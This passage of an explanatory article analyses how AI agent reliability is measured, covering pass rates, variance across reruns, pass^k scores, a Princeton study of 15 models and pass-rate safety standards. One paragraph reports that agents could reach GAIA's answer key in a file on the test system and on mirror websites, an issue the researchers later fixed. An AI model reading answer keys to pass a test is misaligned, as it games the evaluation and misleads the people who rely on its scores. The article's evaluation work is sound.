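The share of scenarios in which a water network meets its limit leaves the spread of pressure open. For an AI agent whose attempts score 1 or 0, the same share fixes the spread, as it did for the refund agent. To see why, write Y for the score and p for the probability of success. Both 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the average of Y² is also p, and the variance is

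Var(Y) = E[Y²] − (E[Y])² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

When success counts as 1 and failure as 0, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts has a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3, whatever its tasks are. The pass rate p determines both the mean and the standard deviation, so an index built from them adds no information. Jung and colleagues' index, 1 − σ/μ, becomes 1 − √((1 − p)/p), which ranks agents exactly as p does. Above p = 0.5 the variance falls as p rises, so requiring a success probability of at least 0.9 also limits the variance to 0.09. The water engineers' complaint that a reliability constraint leaves variance unlimited therefore doesn't apply to pass/fail scores.

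An agent that succeeds on only some of its attempts at each task can have the same pass rate as one that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. The pass rate therefore doesn't show whether results vary between attempts at the same task or only between tasks.

### Within-task and between-task variance

Suppose a tester picks a task at random and runs the agent on it once. Task i has its own success probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these over all tasks. For a fixed task, the variance of the outcome is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Its average over tasks is the *within-task variance*, and the variance of the pᵢ themselves is the *between-task variance*:

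within = E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = p − E[pᵢ²]

between = E[pᵢ²] − p²

When we add the two parts, E[pᵢ²] cancels and leaves p − p², the total variance. At a fixed pass rate, anything that increases one part reduces the other by the same amount. Statisticians call this split the law of total variance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it for agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies it to language models and calls the within part "prediction variance" and the between part "data variance".

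Three invented agents, each with a pass rate of 90 per cent, show how differently failures can be spread across tasks. The *even* agent succeeds on 90 per cent of attempts at every task. The *mixed* agent succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts at half of the tasks and always succeeds on the other half. The *split* agent always succeeds on 90 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Even | Mixed | Split |
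|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Within-task variance | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Between-task variance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If two customers send the same request, the agent succeeds for one and fails for the other with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaged over tasks, this probability is twice the within-task variance. It is 18 per cent for the even agent, 16 per cent for the mixed agent and zero for the split agent.

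Both parts depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of requests, and 80 per cent of the time on another. Its pass rate is 0.35 and its between-task variance is 0.0675. If the two tasks became equally common, the pass rate would rise to 0.5 and the between-task variance to 0.09, with no change in the agent.

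### Estimating the two parts from reruns

Nobody can observe pᵢ directly, and estimating it from a few reruns makes an agent look more uneven than it is. If a tester runs the even agent five times on each task, the agent will pass all five runs on about 59 per cent of tasks and exactly four on about 33 per cent. The observed pass rates will have a variance of 0.018 across tasks, although every true rate is 0.9.

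Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, correct for this. To estimate the within-task variance from R runs per task, they multiply each task's observed pass rate by one minus that rate and by R/(R − 1), then average over tasks. They subtract this estimate, divided by R, from the variance of the observed task rates to estimate the between-task variance. For the even agent, this gives 0.018 − 0.09/5, or 0. One run per task isn't enough to separate the two variances, but two or three gave a usable estimate in their study of 16 models on 99 programming problems. For the median model in that study, differences between problems made up about three quarters of the variance.

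The split also determines how much a tester learns from rerunning the same tasks. With M tasks drawn at random and R runs of each, the variance of the measured pass rate is

between/M + within/(MR).

For 100 tasks and five runs each, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the even agent and 3.0 for the split agent. The split agent's standard error would also be 3.0 with a single run per task, because its reruns only repeat the first result. Treating all 500 runs as independent gives 1.3 points for both agents, which is far too small for the split agent. If only these 100 tasks matter, the between-task term drops out and the split agent's measured rate is exact. Zhou and colleagues found that, in their own data, intervals that pooled all runs were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set.

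### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

This split affects two common scores for repeated attempts in opposite directions. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers developed it for programming, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of several. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. The paper argued that customer service requires consistency and therefore needs this stricter measure.

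If attempts are independent, pass^k for task i is pᵢᵏ, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over tasks gives these scores for the three agents:

| | Even | Mixed | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.9998 | 0.900 |
| pass^5 | 0.590 | 0.664 | 0.900 |

These figures can't be calculated from the pass rate alone. *ReliabilityBench* and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) give the formula pass^k = pᵏ for independent attempts, but they define it for a single task. Applying it to the overall pass rate would give 0.9⁵ = 0.590 for all three agents.

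The formula is too low for the mixed and split agents because of *Jensen's inequality*. For a function that curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. The function xᵏ curves upwards between 0 and 1 when k is 2 or more, so

E[pᵢᵏ] ≥ (E[pᵢ])ᵏ = pᵏ,

with equality only if every task has the same success probability. To see this in the numbers, start with the even agent and raise its success probability to 1 on half of the tasks. Their pass^5 rises from 0.590 to 1, a gain of 0.410. Lowering the other half to 0.8 reduces theirs to 0.328, a loss of only 0.263. The pass rate has not changed, but pass^5 has risen. The curve for pass@k bends the other way, so uneven success lowers it.

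Pass^k also can't exceed the pass rate, because raising a probability to the power k never increases it. At a pass rate of 0.9, pass^5 lies between 0.590 and 0.900. At 0.99, it lies between 0.951 and 0.990, so the higher pass rate leaves much less uncertainty about pass^5.

In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25 per cent. Yao and colleagues took this drop as a sign of fragility. But if the model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 per cent. Much of the variation must therefore have been between tasks.

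A high pass^k can therefore come from high success probabilities on every task or from probabilities that differ widely between tasks. The split agent scores 0.900 for pass^5, and so does an agent that succeeds on 97.9 per cent of attempts at every task. Both would meet a requirement on pass^5 alone, although the split agent fails every attempt at one task in ten. Reporting the pass rate as well would distinguish them.

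*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares pass^k with pass@k and suggests that a low pass^k relative to pass@k means success depends heavily on chance. The algebra supports this reading, since for k = 2 the difference between the two scores is exactly twice the within-task variance.

To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues divide the number of sets of k runs that contain only successes by the total number of sets of k runs. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 6 of the 56 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.107. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.237. This simpler method gives estimates that are too high on average, again because of Jensen's inequality, since chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its fifth power. For the even agent, its estimates would average 0.70 with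 five runs per task and 0.62 with 20, compared with the true value of 0.59. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times, describes both methods, so a reader comparing published scores needs to know which one a tester used.

Both estimators also need comparable runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent refunds an order on its first attempt and nobody resets the database, it faces a different task on its second.

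### Scoring consistency itself

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's *outcome consistency* as the average over tasks of (2pᵢ − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half of the time scores 0. The even agent scores 0.8² = 0.64, the mixed agent scores 0.68, which is the average of 0.36 and 1, and the split agent scores 1.00. Expanding the square gives

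(2pᵢ − 1)² = 1 − 4pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

so outcome consistency is one minus four times the within-task variance. It contains the same information on a scale from 0 to 1.

An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so the score means little without the pass rate. It doesn't fully separate consistency from ability either, although Rabanser and colleagues intend it to. An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of attempts at every task scores 0.96, while one that succeeds on 90 per cent scores 0.64, even though neither agent's success rate varies between tasks. A required pass rate therefore guarantees some consistency. If the required rate is 0.9, outcome consistency is at least 0.64.

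The score is too high when testers calculate it from only a few runs. With five runs per task, as Rabanser and colleagues used, the even agent would score 0.71 on average. They also corrected an error in an earlier preprint's description of the calculation, so scores based on different versions of the paper may not be comparable.

Dividing the between-task variance by the total variance gives the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 for the even agent, 0.11 for the mixed agent and 1 for the split agent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside accuracy in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). They compare two evaluations that have the same accuracy of 73 per cent but correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. The total variance is 0.197 in both, so the within-task variance is 0.067 in the first and 0.138 in the second. Two customers with the same request would get different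 results 13 per cent of the time in the first and 28 per cent in the second.

Among equally accurate agents, a higher correlation means greater consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues advise anyone replacing one component agent with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. This rule can reject a replacement that is more accurate and more consistent on every task. Suppose an agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time on half of its tasks and 90 per cent of the time on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.19. If its replacement succeeds 99 per cent of the time on every task, the correlation drops to 0 because no differences between tasks remain.

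### What the difference means for users

For a single random request, the three agents are equally good, since each fails with probability 0.1. They differ when requests recur.

If an agent has the same 10 per cent chance of failing on every request, one failure doesn't help predict which request will fail next. If someone can detect and undo a failed attempt, one retry reduces the failure rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A retry doesn't help if the agent has already sent money to the wrong account. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone.

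Retrying never helps with the split agent, but a company can look for what the failed requests have in common. If they all involve, say, bookings with a partner airline, staff can handle those bookings and leave the agent with requests on which it always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues prefer this kind of agent because a fixed, identifiable set of failures allows targeted debugging and guardrails. The mixed agent's failures are harder to contain because staff would have to take back half of the work to cover every request on which it sometimes fails.

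This advantage depends on recognising the failing requests in advance, and the users who make those requests may not see it as one. If the split agent fails whenever a customer writes in Portuguese, those customers never receive the service, however often they try. The even agent would give them the same 90 per cent chance as everyone else. A company that looks only at pass rates or outcome consistency would not notice the exclusion.

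*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) uses disagreement among repeated answers as a signal for withholding an answer. The signal is useful for an agent that is sometimes right, but it won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. Agreement among a few answers is also weak evidence of consistency. By the paper's bound, ten identical answers show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the most common answer has a probability of at least 0.57.

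When the outcome is a broken rule instead of a failed task, the even agent is especially easy to exploit, because anyone who repeats any request ten times has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation. The split agent never breaks a rule on nine requests in ten, but a person who finds one of the other requests can make it break a rule every time.

The split agent's failures may also come from the wording of a request. An agent might handle every task under nine wordings out of ten and always fail under the tenth. If each task were tested under only one wording, the agent would appear unable to do 10 per cent of the tasks, even though rewording the request would fix every failure. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore divides the variance into differences between tasks, between wordings of a task, and between reruns of a wording. Its own tests use one run per wording, so they can't separate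 the effect of wording from that of chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variance similarly and requires every wording to keep the same task, answer format and scoring, because otherwise a change of wording would also change the task.

### What a pass/fail score discards

The pass rate determines the variance because each run is scored as either a pass or a fail, though the underlying result is often graded. In *Beyond pass@1*, a program scores each run from 0 to 1, but only a score of exactly 1 counts as a success. Suppose two agents each score 1 on 90 per cent of runs. On the remaining runs, the first scores 0.95, perhaps because it left out a minor step, and the second scores 0. Their mean scores are 0.995 and 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.3. Under pass/fail scoring, both have a pass rate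 of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09.

A pass rate thus counts near misses and gross failures the same, as happened with the loads and strengths in Rockafellar and Royset's example. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a run as a success only if the agent makes exactly the required changes. It also counts an error in the connection to the model as a failure, so a brief outage lowers the pass rate as much as a refund to the wrong customer.

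A pass threshold can also hide variation. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports a group of 18 tasks that one agent failed on all three attempts. Its pass@3 and pass^3 on these tasks were both 0, so its pass/fail results were perfectly consistent, yet its graded scores differed by 0.2 on average between attempts. When scores fall close to the threshold, it can instead exaggerate variation. An agent that passes with a score of 1 on half of its runs and fails with 0.99 on the rest would have an outcome consistency of 0, although the standard deviation of its graded scores is only 0.005.

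Requests that an agent passes to a person are also hard to score as pass or fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a human. Under this rule, the split agent would have a pass rate of 1 if it handed over the requests it can't do. But an agent that handed over every request would have the same pass rate, so testers should report handovers separately.

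Pan and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the type of data, such as pass/fail results, counts or continuous scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) combines two types in a *hurdle* analysis, which records how often runs fail to meet a minimum standard and then measures how much scores vary among the runs that meet it. Selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimated variance, so the paper also reports the variance for all runs. The variation among passing runs doesn't measure how bad the failures are. To measure that, a tester needs to keep the failed runs' graded scores and calculate their average shortfall, as an engineer would for a node that drops below 20 metres.

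## Measuring an AI agent's variation across repeated runs and changed conditions

Nobody knows a real agent's success probability on each task, so a tester has to run the agent many times, change the conditions, and summarize the results. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They presented their work at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and concluded that agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, in their wider sense of the word.

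### The test procedure

The Princeton group used two sets of tasks. The first is 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions require web searches, files or short programs, and an answer counts only if it matches the answer key. The second is 26 tasks from τ-bench's simulated airline, where a run succeeds if the agent leaves the booking database in the correct final state. The group excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

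Each agent first attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions. The group set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever it could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lack this setting, so they ran with their providers' defaults. The simulated airline customer is also a language model, so two runs of the same airline task may differ because the customer behaved differently.

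The group then introduced three kinds of disturbance.

The first was rewording. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They were supposed to keep the meaning, but they can change how hard a task is. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording includes the names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either.

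The second was tool faults. A program intercepted each tool call and, with probability 0.2, simulated a fault. Timeouts made up 30 per cent of these faults, server errors 25 per cent, rate limits 20 per cent and network failures 15 per cent. The rest were incomplete, garbled or empty responses.

This test is milder than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes the agent as retrying after a fault, but in the code the intercepting program retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so only about 2 per cent of calls reach the agent as faults. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault, compared with 89 per cent if the program did not retry.

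The third was a change of format. For example, an airline database might return a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or rename a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber".

### How the scores work

For each disturbance, the *robustness ratio* is the accuracy under disturbance divided by the baseline accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that passes 80 per cent of tasks normally and 72 per cent after rewording scores 0.9.

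*Resource consistency* measures how much an agent's cost, running time and number of calls vary between runs of the same task. The tester calculates the coefficient of variation for each resource, averages these coefficients, and raises e to the negative of that average. For cost alone, five runs at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cents have a coefficient of 0.14 and a score of 0.87. Four runs at 10 cents and one at 50 have a coefficient of 0.89 and a score of 0.41. For a single resource, this score ranks agents in the same order as Jung and colleagues' index, 1 − σ/μ.

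The paper's appendix calculates resource consistency from successful runs only, whereas Princeton's *Methodology* page includes all runs. If an agent gives up early when it fails, including those short runs would make its resource use look erratic.

*Trajectory consistency* compares the actions an agent takes across runs. One score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares their order. Suppose an agent verifies a customer, looks up the booking and issues a refund, but on the next run looks up the booking before verifying the customer. The frequency score is 1 because both runs contain the same actions, but the order score is only 0.33 because turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three steps. The order matters here because the agent should confirm who the customer is before opening their booking.

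### Results for 15 models

The table summarizes the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard that averages each agent's results over the two sets of tasks. Outcome consistency is the average of (2pᵢ − 1)², the score from the previous section.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Average agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 55% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
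| Consistency of action types | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy when tools failed, but the average agent lost 14 per cent of its accuracy when tasks were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when the phrasing changes. The hidden retries partly explain the difference, because they left few calls with a visible fault, whereas every task was reworded.

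Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA, where scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools allow few ways to act on a request, so a slight misreading does little harm. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs differ more. Sampling settings could also explain the result, because many of the larger models are reasoning models, which ran with their default randomness, while the smaller ones ran at temperature zero. Another possible explanation is that weak models fail many tasks every time, which counts as consistent. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent passed 12.9 per cent of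 attempts but tied for the highest outcome consistency of any agent, at 0.84.

The measures can change differently from one another between models, as they did between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The airline results for these models come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, airline | GPT-5.5, airline |
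|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Resource consistency | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

On GAIA, accuracy rose from 33 to 63 per cent while outcome consistency barely changed. This is weaker support for the group's conclusion than it appears, because the total variance of pass/fail scores, p(1 − p) for accuracy p, is almost the same at both levels (0.22 and 0.23). If the same share of that variance came from differences between repeated runs of the same task, outcome consistency would also stay about the same.

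The airline results are a better test because the total variance fell by about a third, from 0.24 to 0.16. Outcome consistency rose by only 0.034, which is too small to interpret with just 26 tasks, since a single task that changes from five identical results to a three–two split lowers the score by 0.037.

GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 for tool faults on GAIA is hard to explain by the faults alone. If 2 per cent of calls fail visibly, a loss this large would require runs to be about 23 calls long and every visible fault to make the run fail. GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy to faults in the airline tasks, so something else may have contributed to the loss on GAIA.

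### A ratio of averages does not measure variation

The robustness ratio compares two averages, so it doesn't show new failures that are offset by new successes. Those successes don't help the customers whose requests used to work and now fail. Suppose an agent passes tasks 1 to 80 of 100 before rewording and tasks 21 to 100 afterwards. Its accuracy is 80 per cent both times and its ratio is 1, although the outcome of 40 tasks has changed.

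The runs that the Princeton group collected could support a measure that does detect this. Let pᵢ be the agent's success probability on task i under the original wording and qᵢ its probability under the new one. A run of each gives different outcomes with probability pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Some of this disagreement would occur anyway. Two runs under the same wording disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) or 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), and the average of these is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). Subtracting it leaves

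pᵢ + qᵢ − 2pᵢqᵢ − (pᵢ − pᵢ²) − (qᵢ − qᵢ²) = (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The extra disagreement caused by rewording is therefore the squared change in success probability, averaged over tasks. It is 0.4 for the agent whose outcomes changed on 40 tasks, but only 0.01 for an agent whose success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on every task. The robustness ratio ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 1 and 0.89. A tester needs both measures, since only the second agent has become worse on average.

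Dividing by the baseline also makes a given loss look larger when the baseline is lower. Rewording lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 9 percentage points on GAIA and 8 on the airline tasks, but the ratios were 0.73 and 0.87 because its baseline accuracy was lower on GAIA.

Capping the score at 1 also biases it downward. Even if a disturbance has no real effect, chance still raises the measured accuracy in some tests and lowers it in others. At a baseline of 80 per cent, results of 77 and 83 per cent score 0.96 and 1, which average 0.98, a slight loss that isn't real. The cap also keeps real improvements from being counted.

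### The corrected consistency score

Outcome consistency does measure variation, but the formula for it in the group's first preprint was wrong. For each task, the formula divided the estimated variance of the results by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed pass rate, and subtracted the quotient from 1. This was meant to compare the variance with the largest possible at that pass rate, but pass/fail results with a given pass rate can have only one variance.

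The estimate was also 5/4 times p̂(1 − p̂), because of a standard adjustment for small samples. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25. The program replaced negative scores with 0, so an agent that passed four runs out of five got the same score as one that passed three.

Princeton attributes the error to the 5/4 adjustment. But if only that adjustment were removed, the quotient would be exactly 1 and mixed tasks would still score 0. The corrected formula fixes this by dividing by 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss, whatever the pass rate. An agent that passes four runs of five now scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04.

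The old scores can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which appears to predate the correction, gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, or 14 of the 26 tasks. This score is not comparable with the 0.80 for GPT-5.2 in the table above, which uses the corrected formula and a different reasoning setting.

With five runs per task, the corrected score is still too high on average. It averages 0.71 instead of 0.64 for the even agent from the previous section, and 0.2 instead of 0 for an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every attempt. A tester can remove this bias by multiplying the score's distance from 1 by 5/4. For GPT-5.5, this lowers outcome consistency from 0.60 to 0.50 on GAIA and from 0.83 to 0.79 on the airline tasks. Two runs of the same task would then end differently 25 per cent of the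 time on GAIA and 11 per cent of the time on the airline tasks.

By these estimates, differences between tasks account for about 46 per cent of GPT-5.5's variance on GAIA and 67 per cent on the airline tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that they account for three quarters of the median model's variance on programming problems. Variation between reruns therefore makes up a larger share on GAIA, where an agent may take a different route through the web each time.

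Faults in the test can also make an agent look consistent. While preparing the final version, the group found that agents could access GAIA's correct answers in a file on the test system and on websites that hosted copies. An agent that finds the answer will tend to pass every time. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task that came with an Excel spreadsheet, and failing every time counts as perfect consistency. The group fixed these problems before producing the final results.

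### Does overall reliability rise more slowly than accuracy?

The group's main result is for a composite score that averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score averages the outcome, trajectory and resource scores, and the robustness score averages the three ratios. Predictability measures how well an agent judges its own success. After each task, the agent states its confidence from 0 to 100 per cent, and the score is one minus the average squared difference between that confidence and the result. The composite leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe violations.

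The failure rate falls from 83 per cent for the least accurate agent to 20 per cent for the most accurate, a reduction of about three quarters. Overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85, which closes about half the gap to the maximum of 1. Reliability therefore lags behind accuracy, but by less than it appears on a graph of the raw scores, because reliability starts at 0.69 and has less room to rise.

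A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, questioned the equal weights and asked whether the measures were correlated, which would make the composite count the same property more than once. The dashboard's figures for the 15 agents offer a partial answer: accuracy correlates at 0.93 with predictability and at 0.92 with overall reliability, but only at 0.43 with outcome consistency.

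Predictability accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the least and most accurate agents. Much of that contribution could arise even if the more accurate agents were no better at assessing their chances of success. An agent that always states a confidence of 90 per cent would score 0.43 for predictability if it passed 30 per cent of tasks and 0.83 if it passed 80 per cent. Predictability therefore depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

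The composite score is also a poor guide to variation. On GAIA, an agent with 26 per cent accuracy and one with 76 per cent both score 0.82 for overall reliability. Their outcomes are about equally consistent, but the less accurate agent varies less in its actions and slightly less in its resource use. The more accurate agent is better at judging its own answers. Someone choosing between them would need their accuracy and the separate reliability scores.

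*EDA benchmark leaderboard July 14 2026 update* (2026), from the company deepsense.ai, also combines average performance and repeatability into one number. Claude Sonnet 5, which the Princeton group did not test, and GPT-5.4 both had a mean score of 0.23 on its analytical tasks, but their adjusted scores were 0.10 and 0.07 respectively. Gemini 3.5 Flash also had an adjusted score of 0.10, but with a mean of 0.24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.07 with a mean of 0.21. As with Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratio, a reader who sees only the adjusted score can't tell how much of it comes from the mean and how much from the spread.

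### Limits of the study and objections to it

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do in practice. They also tested each set with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another scaffold could produce different scores. Pan and colleagues argue more generally that reliability claims hold only for the exact configuration tested. If a company changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it has to repeat the affected tests.

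Another limitation is that the study ran agents at temperature zero. The best accuracy may require a higher setting, in which case the study could overestimate how consistent agents are in normal use. The choice of measures is also partly subjective, although Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that they chose the measures before running the experiments so that the results could not influence the choice.

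The same post considers whether reliability is improving slowly in absolute terms or only relative to accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. According to the post, it probably won't, because the step from 90 to 99 per cent is likely to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. In reply to the objection that capable models will also be reliable, they say this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching. In the post, they estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue.

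For outcome consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a high pass rate already guarantees some consistency. At 90 per cent accuracy, two runs of the same task can disagree at most 18 per cent of the time. That limit falls to 2 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy and 0.2 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

No such limit applies to robustness. An agent that passes every task in its original wording could still fail all of them when a user words them differently, and only a test with other wordings would show this. The reply is therefore much stronger for changed conditions than for reruns.

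Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may get past an obstacle that would stop an agent that follows a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users give consistency measures less weight or leave them out.

This objection applies to trajectory consistency but hardly to outcome consistency. The dashboard describes outcome consistency as returning the same final response every time, but the formula only compares whether runs pass or fail. A brainstorming tool that produces five different sets of good ideas scores 1, and so does an agent that gives five different wrong answers to the same question. A tester has to compare the actual answers to detect the second case.

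## Setting and verifying a pass-rate safety requirement for an AI system

Violations such as an agent paying a refund to the wrong person either happen or don't, so a limit on them is usually written as a minimum pass rate. The requirement also has to state the conditions in which the rate applies and limit the harm that the remaining failures may do. Testers then need enough runs to distinguish an agent that meets the rate from one that narrowly misses it.

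### What existing rules require

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets a pass rate for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It requires that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output contain none of 31 listed types of safety risk, which range from promoting terrorism to violating business ethics.

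An appendix of reference methods describes the test. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000 and checks the answers by hand. A second check, also of at least 1,000 questions, uses software, and the pass rate must be at least 90 per cent in both. The model should also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. Without the limit on wrong refusals, a model could pass the refusal test by refusing everything. TC260, the committee that later proposed the national standard, had already set the same thresholds in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

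Both documents pool the 31 risks into one pass rate and set no minimum for any single risk. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. With a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 150 questions on three risks, answer everything else acceptably, and score 92.5 per cent.

The 2025 standard is stricter about training data. A provider may not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", even if its other sources are clean. Text, images, audio and video must also be sampled separately and checked by hand, and at least 96 per cent of each sample must be acceptable, whereas the 2024 document sampled all the training data together. A similar minimum for each risk would close the gap in the output test.

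Like any pass rate, the 90 per cent minimum also limits the variance of pass/fail scores. But the test doesn't require asking any question more than once, so it can't distinguish a model like the split agent from one like the even agent.

The question bank concentrates on risky subjects, and the standard defines model output as the raw text before filtering, so the threshold doesn't imply that a tenth of everyday answers may be unsafe. Ordinary use is probably safer, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing what users ask and what the filters remove.

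In rules for automatic emergency braking in cars, "robustness" refers to the test procedure. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists an amendment, in force since January 2021, that aims to make the procedure more robust and deals with the number of test runs and the analysis of failures. The description mentions no limit on how much braking varies from run to run. The UN working party had also considered a paragraph on judging braking systems statistically from their unsuccessful tests. The car makers' association supported it, but GlobalAutoRegs records that the working party removed it from the proposal and postponed the question.

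The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement and for evaluators to report the variance for each task, the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average.

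According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and separately requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. A language model that samples its words randomly could not meet the second requirement, however rarely it failed.

### A requirement for a refund agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent to pay refunds without supervision. Its requirement might look like this, with invented figures.

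| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Violation | Paying without an identity check, paying the wrong person or amount, or revealing another customer's data |
| Conditions | Ten, including typing errors, requests in Portuguese, tool faults and changed data formats |
| Floor | At least 99% of runs without a violation in each condition |
| Repeated use | No violation in any of five runs on at least 98% of tasks |
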